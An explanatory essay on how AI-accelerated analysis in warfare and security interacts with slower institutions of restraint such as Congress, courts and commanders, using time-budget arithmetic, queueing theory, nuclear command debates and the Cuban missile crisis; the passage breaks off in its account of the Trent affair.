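# Machine-Speed Analysis and the Slower Institutions That Restrain Power

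## How long analysis, decisions and restraint take

In warfare, computer security and law, artificial intelligence can now do in minutes some analysis that once took a team days, such as sorting surveillance images, finding a flaw in a program or summarising a case file. The people whose job is to check such work, object to it or refuse to act on it have not sped up to match. Legislatures still have to meet, judges have to hear both sides, and commanders need time to ask questions.

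The war that the United States began against Iran in 2026 shows how quickly forces can strike and how much longer legal limits can take to apply. US forces opened their attack at 1:15 a.m. Washington time on 28 February and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Department of War press briefing (2026) two days later. Under the *War Powers Resolution* (1973), the president had 48 hours to send Congress a written report, and 60 days after that to end the fighting unless Congress authorised it. His notice reached lawmakers on 2 March, so the 60 days ran until 1 May, CBS News reported. By 6 April US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the military command that ran the campaign.

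### Terms

An *institution of restraint* is a body or officer whose consent, review or objection can prevent or stop a use of power. Examples are a legislature that must authorise a war, a judge who can suspend a government order, and a commander who can remove an entry from a target list.

The *decision window* is the time from the first notice of a problem until events remove the choice. Part of it goes on *analysis time*, the time people or machines spend turning information into an assessment and a set of options. What remains is *deliberation time*, in which people can question the assessment, consult, object and change their minds. Leaving aside the time it takes to send and carry out an order, the relation is simple:

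deliberation time = decision window − analysis time

Suppose a government has 24 hours before an ultimatum expires, and its analysts need 18 of them, leaving ministers six hours to argue. Software that cuts the analysis to one hour gives ministers 23 hours if the deadline stays the same. If the other side has similar software and sets a three-hour ultimatum, ministers have two hours, less than they had without the software.

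A *tempo mismatch* occurs when action becomes possible faster than an institution of restraint can examine it. Slowness alone does not produce one, since a court that takes a month over a case is fast enough if nothing irreversible can happen for two months. Late notice can produce a mismatch even when the action took a long time to prepare. Caine said the first day of the Iran war followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against that set of targets, then about 30 days of moving ships, aircraft and troops into the region. The plan was highly classified to preserve surprise, so anyone who learned of it from the news had a far shorter decision window than the officers who drew it up.

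### Why some of the slowness is deliberate

In *The Politics of Speed* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University argues that diplomacy, law and democratic oversight are slow by design, so that people can weigh consequences and build legitimacy. He calls the growing distance between these institutions and fast technical systems the "velocity gap". The essay offers no measurements.

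The first report of an event is often wrong, and a second source, a witness or a better photograph may appear only hours or days later, too late for a body that has already decided. People with a reason to object also need time to learn of the proposal, understand it and find a way to be heard. Those who have had a chance to argue and vote are more likely to treat the result as binding even when they lose, which matters a good deal when the result is a war or a prison sentence.

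The War Powers Resolution requires some deliberation. Its stated purpose is to have the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president govern the use of force, and when a measure on the fighting reaches the Senate floor, supporters and opponents get equal time to debate it. The law also accepts that speed is sometimes necessary, and recognises the president's power to send forces into combat when an attack on the United States creates a national emergency.

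Much institutional delay comes from backlogs, staff shortages and outdated procedures, which slow a body down without improving its judgement. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought want societies to preserve the ability to deliberate, but they also want governments to remove bureaucracy that makes it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI. A court can work faster by shortening either its queue or its hearings, but shorter hearings leave less time for argument.

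### Some durations

The figures below come from different kinds of sources. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports "breakout time", which is how quickly criminals who have broken into one computer move on to another. The company sells protection against such intruders and counts the cases it observes, so its averages may not hold for every network. Its later *2026 Threat Hunting Report* covers attacks on newly disclosed software flaws. The missile figure comes from the French theorist Paul Virilio's *Speed and Politics* (1977) and refers to the early 1970s. It is an essayist's round number for warning time, which is shorter than flight time. The legal periods are limits set by a statute, and the bodies concerned may act sooner or miss them.

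| Activity | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal intruder moves from one computer to another, fastest case in 2025 | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Warning of a ballistic missile attack, 1972 | about 10 minutes | Virilio |
| Criminal intruder moves from one computer to another, average for 2025 | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Final presidential order to first US strikes on Iran | 9 hours 37 minutes | Department of War |
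| Publication of a working attack on a critical software flaw to its use by hackers linked to China | within 24 hours | CrowdStrike |
| President's report to Congress after sending forces into hostilities | 48 hours | U.S. Congress |
| Fast-track vote in both chambers to order forces home, if the chambers agree | up to 36 days | U.S. Congress |
| Planning for the first strikes on Iran | months to years | Department of War |
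| Founding of the United Nations, IMF, World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union | under 80 months | MacAskill and Moorhouse |

Each chamber has up to 15 days for committee consideration and three for a floor vote, which makes 36 days in total. If the two chambers pass different versions, reconciling them can add another 12 days.

Planning an air campaign can take as long as passing a law, and the fast part comes only once the preparation is complete. A delay before the strikes does not guarantee that anyone will use it to reconsider. President Trump's final order to strike Iran, as Caine read it out, included the words "No aborts". More than nine hours passed between that order and the first strikes, while crews loaded weapons and rehearsed and two carrier groups moved towards their launch points.

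### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse examine what happens if technology as a whole speeds up, starting with a comparison of growth rates. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the number of AI systems companies could run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model falls roughly tenfold and the stock of computing hardware for running models grows about 2.5-fold.

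Growth in AI research effort hardly affects the total while AI contributes little, but greatly increases it once AI contributes as much as human researchers do. If the two are equal in one year and the trends hold, the combined effort a year later is about 13 times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Their conclusion depends on the trends lasting until AI matches human researchers, and on extra research effort turning into working technology. They concede that extra effort will produce technology more readily in some fields than in others. Mathematics and computer science can advance by reasoning and simulation, whereas particle physics and drug development have to wait for slow or expensive experiments.

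To convey what such a decade would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, starting in 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place late that year. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Governments set up the United Nations, NATO and the other post-war institutions in less than eight months, and astronauts reach the Moon in mid-1929.

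In MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment, which compresses the century after 1925 into ten years, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 falls in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer aboard a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, who wrote afterwards that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, its choice would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's recollection, but he was in the room and was writing about this exact question.

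Compressing the Cuban Missile Crisis into 31 hours would be dangerous only if the people in it still thought, talked and slept at the ordinary rate. If every process sped up equally, including Kennedy's and Khrushchev's thinking, history would come out unchanged, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. They therefore describe the problem as *asymmetric acceleration*, in which technology speeds up but human thought, conversation and learning do not, and many political institutions keep to rigid schedules, as if everything but technology had slowed down.

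In their second thought experiment, technology advances from 1925 to 2025 exactly as it did, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a waking day of about sixteen and a half hours. People would have to understand the same inventions and prevent the same wars in a tenth of the time.

The compressed century combines two difficulties that can occur separately. The first is crowding. If a hundred years' worth of new weapons and disputes arrive in ten, governments face more hard decisions each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that nuclear close calls would come more than once a year. The second is compression, in which governments have less time for each decision, as in the 31-hour crisis. Faster research leads fairly directly to crowding, but it leads to compression only if the new technology also lets opponents act sooner or makes them believe they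 must. A naval blockade still moves at the speed of ships, so a crisis that depends on one would not become ten times shorter just because laboratories were ten times as productive.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, perhaps significantly, but they argue that good decisions would still take as long as human thinking and institutional schedules require, and that learning by trial and error over a lifetime would be too slow. They therefore want governments to settle some questions, such as how to prevent extreme concentrations of power, before progress speeds up. They do not argue that rapid progress would be worse than ordinary progress.

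### Virilio on speed and politics

Virilio, an urban theorist who wrote about war, had made a related argument almost fifty years earlier, about missiles rather than AI. He coined the word "dromology", from the Greek for a racecourse, for the study of speed and its political effects, as The Philosophical Salon's *Pure Jet Lag* (2018) recounts. The English edition of *Speed & Politics* (1986) argues that for most of history distance gave defenders time. An army could give up ground to gain days, and in the early 1940s Paris was still six days' walk from the border, or three hours by car. Aircraft and then missiles shortened that time, until weapons threatened to reduce the time for political decision "to nothing".

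Virilio expected shorter warning times to concentrate power first in a single head of state, because nobody else could be consulted in time. If warning then fell below a minute, he expected even that person to be too slow, and governments to hand the decision to automated defence systems. He therefore thought disarmament meant slowing weapons down as well as reducing their number. Andy Owen, a former British intelligence officer, applies Virilio's ideas to the competition over AI in *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter* and concludes that societies should slow technological progress itself.

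Virilio wrote as if the trend could not be reversed, but some of his own examples suggest otherwise. He reports that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up anti-missile defences because, in a surprise attack, the lowest level of command would have had to launch interceptors without asking anyone, and both governments preferred to keep the decision with their leaders. He also describes the hot line, the direct link that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American reconnaissance ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft in response. Soviet officers were watching the aircraft on radar and might have mistaken them for the start of an attack on their side. Washington used the hot line to explain at once what the aircraft were doing, which reassured Moscow.

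## What happens to the time that faster analysis saves

Analysis and argument do not fill the whole decision window. Someone has to confirm that the first alarming report is true, officials have to sign an order, and others have to carry it out. Counting every step gives a time budget:

decision window = detection + analysis + deliberation + authorisation + execution

Deliberation still gets whatever the other steps leave over.

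Suppose a government has 48 hours to answer an ultimatum. Its staff need 4 hours to confirm the facts and 20 to analyse them. Officials need 4 hours to authorise a response and 2 to carry it out, which leaves ministers 18 hours to debate. The government then buys a decision-support system, software that assesses information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. Analysis now takes 1 hour, so ministers have 37 hours to debate if nothing else changes. If the rival government also speeds up and sets a 24-hour deadline, ministers have 13 hours, 5 fewer than they had without the software.

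| Situation (all figures in hours) | Window | Detection | Analysis | Deliberation | Authorisation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 48 | 4 | 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| Software, same deadline | 48 | 4 | 1 | 37 | 4 | 2 |
| Software on both sides, shorter deadline | 24 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Break-even | 29 | 4 | 1 | 18 | 4 | 2 |

The software saves 19 hours of analysis, so ministers gain time as long as the window shrinks by less than 19 hours. At the break-even window of 29 hours, they have the same 18 hours they started with. If the window is shorter than 11 hours, the other steps take all of it. These figures assume that ministers accept the analysis without checking it. If their advisers need 6 hours to check the software's work, the saving drops to 13 hours and the break-even window rises to 35 hours.

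In real crises, ministers start arguing before the analysis is ready, and a good question from one of them can send the analysts back to work. When the steps overlap like this, faster analysis saves less time than the arithmetic implies.

### Where the saved hours go

Ministers who still have their full 48 hours can spend the extra 19 hours on deliberation. They can call an ally, hear out an official who disagrees, or sleep before they decide.

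They can also stop after their usual 18 hours of argument and act at hour 29. A government that fears its rival will move first has a strong reason to do this, and acting early shortens the time its rival has to think. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told a Senate committee "We absolutely have to stay ahead" on AI and gave faster targeting as one of the reasons. Elise Annett, in a commentary for the US National Defense University, predicts that differences in the quality and speed of decisions will be decisive between rival militaries.

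The government can instead take on more cases. If an assessment that took 20 hours now takes one, the same analysts can produce twenty times as many. A reviewer who has 40 hours a week to check them can spend two hours on each of 20 cases, but only six minutes on each of 400. Giving each of the 400 two hours would take 20 reviewers.

Military targeting has already changed on something like this scale. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used an AI-enabled system called Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the number of targets stays the same, each member of the smaller team is responsible for a hundred times as many. The comparison comes from a demonstration and counts staff, so it does not show how long anyone spent on each target, which became a pressing question in the Iran war.

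### Why a fast step makes a slow one busier

Cases that arrive faster than people can review them form a queue, and the queue becomes a problem well before the reviewer runs out of hours. The simplest result in queueing theory is

average wait = average service time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The service time is how long the reviewer spends on one case, and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the incoming work requires. For example, a reviewer who spends 24 minutes on each case can handle 20 in an eight-hour day.

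| Cases arriving a day | ρ | Average wait, in service times | Average wait, in working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 24 minutes |
| 18 | 0.9 | 9 | 3 hours 36 minutes |
| 19 | 0.95 | 19 | 7 hours 36 minutes |

Raising arrivals from 18 to 19 cases a day more than doubles the average wait. The formula assumes a single reviewer who takes cases in the order they arrive. Cases arrive randomly and independently, none leaves the queue before review, and most reviews are short but a few are very long. The load, ρ, stays steady long enough for the average to settle. Under these conditions, the chance that a new case finds n others ahead of it is (1 − ρ) × ρⁿ, so the average number ahead is ρ / (1 − ρ). Multiplying that number by the average review time gives the average wait.

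If every review took exactly 24 minutes, the average wait would be half as long. If cases arrived in bunches, as they tend to in a crisis, the wait would be longer. Several reviewers sharing one queue would cut the wait sharply. Once ρ reaches 1, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows without limit.

The slowest step in a process, its bottleneck, sets the pace of the whole. In an office where analysts complete 10 cases a day and the reviewer can handle 20, analysis is the bottleneck. Software that lets the analysts complete 200 a day makes review the bottleneck. Analysis is twenty times as fast, but the office finishes only twice as many cases, and each day another 180 are left waiting for review. The office can hire more reviewers, drop cases, let the backlog grow or have the reviewer spend less time on each case. A court has much the same options when lawyers use AI to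 file more documents.

This waiting counts as authorisation in the time budget. If the wait for a signature grows by 19 hours, ministers lose all the time the software saved them in analysis.

### The case that AI buys time

The fullest argument that automation can give leaders more time to think comes from research on nuclear weapons, where time is shortest. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that satellites and other sensors already produce more data than human operators can follow, and that software to sort it would let leaders see roughly what an adversary's forces were doing when they might otherwise assume the worst. An adversary who knew this would also have less reason to try a surprise attack.

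Horowitz and colleagues argue that time can also be saved after leaders decide to launch. If machines transmit a launch order and retarget the missiles within seconds, leaders can wait longer before giving it. But authorisation and execution are also the steps at which somebody might notice a mistake or refuse, and Horowitz and colleagues concede that a faster process may contain fewer safeguards against accident or misuse.

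Automation may also give leaders more time to decide by making it safe to wait. Former Soviet officers described a system called Perimeter that, once switched on in a crisis, would have passed launch authority to officers in a bunker if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the General Staff was lost. Accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. By these accounts, it was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning, because retaliation would no longer depend on their survival.

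General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, made a simpler version of the argument. He said AI could give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He insisted that a person must still decide. He also wanted to be able to give the president options in minutes instead of hours, according to the magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*. Cotton was describing what he hoped AI would do, and he cited no trial in which a president or a stand-in used the time saved.

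### The case that rivalry uses it up

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that militaries will give people a few minutes to think only where the delay would not lose the battle. When two swarms of armed drones face each other at close range, a pause of seconds could be fatal, so software would have to evade or counter-attack by itself, and it might do so after mistaking a glint of sunlight for an attack. Writers on the subject use the term "flash war" for the rapid escalation that could follow.

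During the Cold War, American and Soviet officers received several false warnings of nuclear attack and found the errors by checking again. They had time because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber several hours. Altmann and Sauer expect armed forces that compete on speed to give up this second check, since it makes them slower than an opponent who skips it. They also quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to do so.

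The paper is about weapons that choose and attack targets themselves, and it argues that the danger of escalation arises when both sides have them. A decision-support system keeps a person in charge, at least formally, but the competitive pressure is similar because a staff that questions a recommendation for an hour is slower than one that approves it in a minute. The paper has no examples of armed forces abandoning a human check to keep up. It relies on the Cold War record and on runaway interactions between trading and pricing programs.

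Horowitz made a version of this argument in "When Speed Kills" (2019). According to GovAI's summary of his talk on the article, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, autonomous weapons could upset deterrence through their greater speed and the loss of human control over battlefield choices. He returned to the problem of speed in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). A government that fears losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons might plan to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, or pre-delegate authority, giving commanders permission in advance to act under stated conditions. Either choice moves the deliberation to peacetime, when nobody yet knows the facts of the crisis.

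Horowitz and colleagues suggest in a footnote to the 2019 paper that both arguments may be right. Automation that speeds up one side may give that side's leaders more time, while the same automation on both sides may do harm. They refer to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who called the advantage of striking first in a crisis the "premium on haste".

The time budget shows why both sides might speed up anyway. Suppose the government has a 48-hour window if its rival keeps its old methods and a 24-hour window if the rival speeds up. The table gives the government's deliberation time in each case.

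| | Rival keeps its old methods | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps its old methods | 18 hours | None, and the other steps overrun by 6 hours |
| Government speeds up | 37 hours | 13 hours |

Whatever the rival does, the government has more time if it speeds up. A rival in the same position reasons the same way, and both end up with 13 hours instead of the 18 they had before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments would be better off if they kept the software and agreed never to set each other a deadline shorter than 29 hours, provided each trusted the other to keep the agreement.

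The result depends on the rival's speed setting the length of the window, which is true of a dogfight between drones but less true of a missile attack. A missile's flight time doesn't depend on the attacker's software, so any minutes saved in recognising the launch go to the defender's leaders. Those minutes are few, because the US president would have at best tens of minutes to choose a response, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, and faster analysis cannot save more time than the analysis used to take. In other nuclear crises leaders may have days or weeks, as the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out, and the deadline then depends much more on what each side believes the other is about to do.

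### Trust in the software and confidence in the weapons

In the 2026 article, Horowitz suggests that whether each argument holds depends on how well a military's trust in AI matches what the software can do, and on how sure its government is that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability).

He suggests that trust often passes through three stages as a technology matures. Early on, people expect too much of it and fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft because they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar, even though the crews had the final say over firing. In such cases, people may have time to question the machine but see no reason to do so.

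Later, often after accidents, people trust the technology less than it deserves. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available. In a missile-warning centre, this *trust gap* could lead officers to ignore a tool that would have exposed a false alarm in time. With more experience, people's trust comes to match the technology's performance, and Horowitz expects the risk to be lowest then. Even so, he sees some use in a little extra doubt about missile warnings, as a hedge against automation bias.

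Horowitz has some experimental support for this. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, he describes a study with Lauren Kahn in which people who knew nothing about AI avoided relying on it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and people who knew more judged it more accurately. But the study compared people with different amounts of knowledge and did not follow a military through the three stages of his model. Horowitz calls the model notional and gives no way to tell which stage an organisation is currently in.

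Horowitz's argument about second-strike forces bears more directly on haste. If a government is sure that it can retaliate, he said in the Texas National Security Review interview, "it doesn't matter how fast somebody is coming at you". It can wait, and has little reason to hand decisions to risky software. A government that expects to lose its leaders or weapons in the first minutes of an attack has a strong reason to hurry. Horowitz worries most about North Korea and also mentions Pakistan. He concedes that the problem could be much wider, since Russia and China have feared an American first strike for decades and better conventional weapons could deepen that fear.

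According to Horowitz, autocratic leaders may have a further reason to automate, because they distrust their own soldiers and AI would let them rely on fewer of them. Having fewer officers in the chain of command also leaves fewer people who might refuse an order. But leaders of all kinds like to keep control of a crisis, which gives them a reason not to hand it to a machine. Horowitz says the evidence is too thin for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. He does not conclude that armed forces should hold back, and in the interview he complained that the Pentagon had been too slow to expand the use of AI tools that work.

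Knowing exactly how far to rely on their software would help people use the time they have, but would not give them more of it. The ministers with a 24-hour deadline would still have only 13 hours to argue. Confidence in second-strike forces might provide more time, since a government that can retaliate after an attack does not have to act before it lands.

### When people used the tools

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024), by Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a workshop on a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The participants, who were experts on technology and the region, worked with an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. Before relying on its advice, they wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it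 did, and to compare its answers with those of the human experts in the room. Consulting the assistant and deciding whether to trust it took time.

Chivvis and Kavanagh found that outside events could also cause delay. In the scenario, a fake video showed Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would have to work out whether it was real while the public was already demanding a tougher response. The participants struggled to interpret China's moves once they learned that an AI system might be choosing them, since an aggressive move could be deliberate policy or a malfunction.

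Chivvis and Kavanagh thought such a delay could make the United States lose the initiative, but could also be worthwhile if the AI made leaders consider options they had overlooked. The AI could also narrow the discussion. One participant compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and a junior analyst might hesitate to contradict either. The workshop was a single discussion about software that did not exist, so it cannot show how long checking would take.

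Later, a US Army brigade saved a good deal of time by using real AI tools on a training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the exercise for the Modern War Institute at West Point. One officer talked through a defensive plan for twenty minutes in front of a map, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's standard format. The staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. The captains say this is much faster than most brigades manage on such exercises, though they give no timings for a comparable staff without the tools.

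They value the result mainly for the "cognitive time" it gave the commander and staff to work out what the enemy was doing and how much risk to accept. An Army planning rule also reserves two-thirds of the available planning time for subordinate units, which prevented headquarters from keeping too much of it.

The drafts contained mistakes, including wrong unit names, invented control measures and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught them because they treated everything the AI produced as unchecked. The captains warn that the exercise took place on unclassified systems with good connections, and that the advantage would disappear if Russian or Chinese staffs adopted similar tools faster.

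The brigade mostly used AI for near-clerical work, such as extracting tasks from long documents and putting spoken plans into the required form. Its officers could check a draft against what they had just said. They developed the courses of action themselves, at the map with the commander. The Carnegie participants, by contrast, asked their imaginary assistant for courses of action and then had to find out whether its reasoning was sound. The US Air Force now wants AI to generate courses of action for its battle managers, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, so its officers will have to check the AI's reasoning during a battle.

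## International crises in which delay changed the outcome

Past crises can show, up to a point, what leaders do with extra time when a real war is possible, because governments had weeks to act in some and hours in others. Workshops and exercises cannot show this. Delay can enter a crisis in several ways, with different effects.

*Slow information* means news of an event, or a message between governments, takes hours or weeks to arrive. It can calm a dispute if each side accepts that the other's answer cannot come sooner, but it can also leave a government acting on outdated facts. *Slow decision* means leaders have the facts but keep arguing, or wait for a meeting or a vote. *Slow movement of forces* means troops, ships and aircraft need days or weeks to get into position. It lets leaders change their minds after giving an order, unless the movement frightens the opponent into attacking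 first.

### Cuba, October 1962

Slow information nearly spoiled the American response to the Cuban missile crisis before it began. Soviet nuclear missiles started to arrive in Cuba in early September 1962, according to a Hoover Institution (2012) essay on the intelligence failures before the crisis. On 19 September, US intelligence agencies still judged that a Soviet nuclear base there would be incompatible with Soviet policy. No U-2 spy plane flew over Cuba between 29 August and 14 October, partly because of bad weather and partly because officials did not want to provoke an attack by the new anti-aircraft missiles, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). President Kennedy learned of the nuclear missiles on 16 October, more than a month after the first ones landed.

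The Joint Chiefs of Staff met at ten on the morning of October 16. An intelligence officer told them that an all-out effort could make the missiles ready to fire within 24 hours. General Seth McKee of the Air Force warned that waiting until the missiles were ready could start a nuclear war, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16*. The chiefs had agreed on military action before the president held his first meeting on the crisis.

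Kennedy's advisers gathered at 11:45, and he taped the discussion. According to the JFK Library's transcript, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, set out two courses, a sudden strike or a build-up of pressure that would give the other side a chance to back down. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked everyone to accept that any air strike must come before the missiles were operational, since the Soviet crews might otherwise launch them. He said an attack could start within days, or within hours if necessary, and an invasion about seven days after that. Towards the end Kennedy said "we're going to take out these, uh, missiles", and treated only a wider air attack and an invasion as undecided. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, asked whether he had definitely decided against a political approach, and was told that the staff would develop both.

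General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, left with much the same impression. He noted in *Memorandum for the record, October 16* that the president was certain the United States should at least take out all the known missiles.

Kennedy's advisers could argue at length only while the public and the Soviet government did not know they had found the missiles. McNamara guessed the secret would last a week, and Kennedy spoke of two or three days. In *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, Naftali and Zelikow describe how Kennedy kept to his announced schedule that afternoon, including a formal lunch, while the Pentagon studied a quick air strike.

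By 18 October Kennedy and many of his advisers were leaning towards a naval blockade, which would give the Soviet leaders time to reconsider, according to the History News Network. McNamara argued for it at the National Security Council meeting on 20 October. He conceded that a blockade would take a long time to remove the missiles and might make the United States look weak. But he said an air strike would take 800 sorties, kill several thousand Russians, destroy at best two-thirds of the missiles and possibly lead to a general war. Taylor answered that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, because the crews would soon hide them.

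Kennedy agreed that the threat grew each day, and cited an estimate that some fifty missiles would be operational by mid-December. He chose the blockade anyway and told the armed forces to be ready to strike the missile sites in three days. According to the JFK Library minutes, he expected to know within a day or two of starting the blockade whether work on the sites had stopped, which would help him choose his next move.

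Reflection may not fully explain why advisers moved from an air strike to a blockade. On 16 October McNamara had said that he would strongly oppose an air attack on a launcher that had its warhead and was ready to fire. By 20 October the CIA was reporting that sixteen missiles were operational and that their crews could fire them about eighteen hours after an order. While the advisers deliberated, Soviet crews had finished work that made a strike look more dangerous. Reflection and the Soviet progress both favoured the blockade, although neither changed Taylor's mind. The documents do not show how much each contributed.

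Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October and called it a "quarantine", because a blockade was legally an act of war. American troops and equipment were already moving to the south-eastern United States. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, estimates that a full bombardment could have begun about a week later and an invasion a week after that. He argues that this preparation time determined how long there was to reach a peaceful settlement. He thinks Kennedy would more likely than not have ordered the invasion if Khrushchev had not backed down, because American voters expected their presidents to be tough on communism.

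Messages moved slowly enough to cause confusion during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A messenger handed Khrushchev's letter of 26 October to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. Khrushchev (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, compared the crisis to a knot that grew tighter as both sides pulled. He suggested that an American promise not to invade Cuba would remove the need for Soviet military specialists there. Embassy staff translated the letter and telegraphed it in sections, and the White House received it at 9:15 that evening, eleven and a half hours after delivery, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis* timeline. Official messages typically took about six hours, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*, so both sides also used unofficial channels such as television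 correspondents.

Before Washington answered Khrushchev's first letter, Moscow published a second, tougher message demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. On 27 October McNamara noticed that the two messages contradicted each other and asked his colleagues which had come first. In his memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) recalls that he and the president's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, left the room and drafted a reply in 45 minutes. The reply accepted the offer in the first letter and barely mentioned the second.

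That same day a Soviet anti-aircraft missile in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Soviet officers on the island had fired without Moscow's approval, an example of the loss of control that Glaeser thinks both leaders suffered once their units left their peacetime routines. At first, the president's advisers agreed almost unanimously to bomb the anti-aircraft sites the next morning. The president asked for proof that the plane had not crashed by accident, and then put off the attack.

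Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador that evening. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* that Kennedy kept returning to the shortage of time. Kennedy warned that taking time to find a way out was "very risky" and asked for an answer the next day, though he called this a request and not an ultimatum. Moscow then stopped relying on the telegraph, and Gromyko (1962) told Dobrynin in *Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko's Instructions to the USSR Ambassador to the USA* that Khrushchev's answer would go out by radio. President Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, replied to the broadcast before the official text had reached him.

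### How far to trust Robert Kennedy's judgement

The Cuban missile crisis was settled under a deadline of about a day, when the main terms were already on paper. Robert Kennedy said a 24-hour deadline would have led to a riskier choice, but he was referring to the first week, when the advisers had to decide between a strike and a blockade. He named both publicity and haste as dangers. He also wrote that, perhaps surprisingly, leaders have time to argue in most great crises.

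Robert Kennedy is not an impartial witness to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Theodore Sorensen helped put together his memoir, *Thirteen Days*, and for decades historians based a heroic view of Kennedy's role on it, according to American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007). On 18 October Kennedy asked scornfully whether a blockade had ever brought anybody down, and the next day he argued for eliminating the threat at once, according to the History News Network. By 20 October he wanted a blockade first and an air strike if the Soviet crews kept building. He wrote that he had told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, there could be no bargain over the missiles in Turkey, but Dobrynin reported him as saying that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty and needed four or five months to remove them.

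The tape of 16 October also supports his judgement about time, because it shows the president leaning towards an attack. The Hoover Institution essay concludes that a decision on the first day instead of the seventh would have meant an air strike, which could well have led to nuclear war. The strike was likely in that case but not certain, because the president had given no order and the chiefs themselves wanted to wait until Tuesday 23 October, when their forces would be ready. Unless he had chosen to strike within hours, he would have had several days to cancel.

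The extra days also left one dangerous mistake uncorrected. McNamara told the meeting on 20 October that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba. There were nearly 42,000, and some of them had short-range nuclear weapons ready to use against an invasion. US intelligence did not learn the full number for another 25 years.

### The Trent affair

In the Trent affair of 1861, news travelled slowly between the US and British governments. On 8 November, during the American Civil War, a US Navy captain named Charles Wilkes stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and seized two envoys of the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states. Northerners celebrated him. The transatlantic telegraph cable was not working, so the news went by ship and reached Britain on 25 November, according to the Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Trent Affair*, which treats the delay as critical to avoiding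 war.

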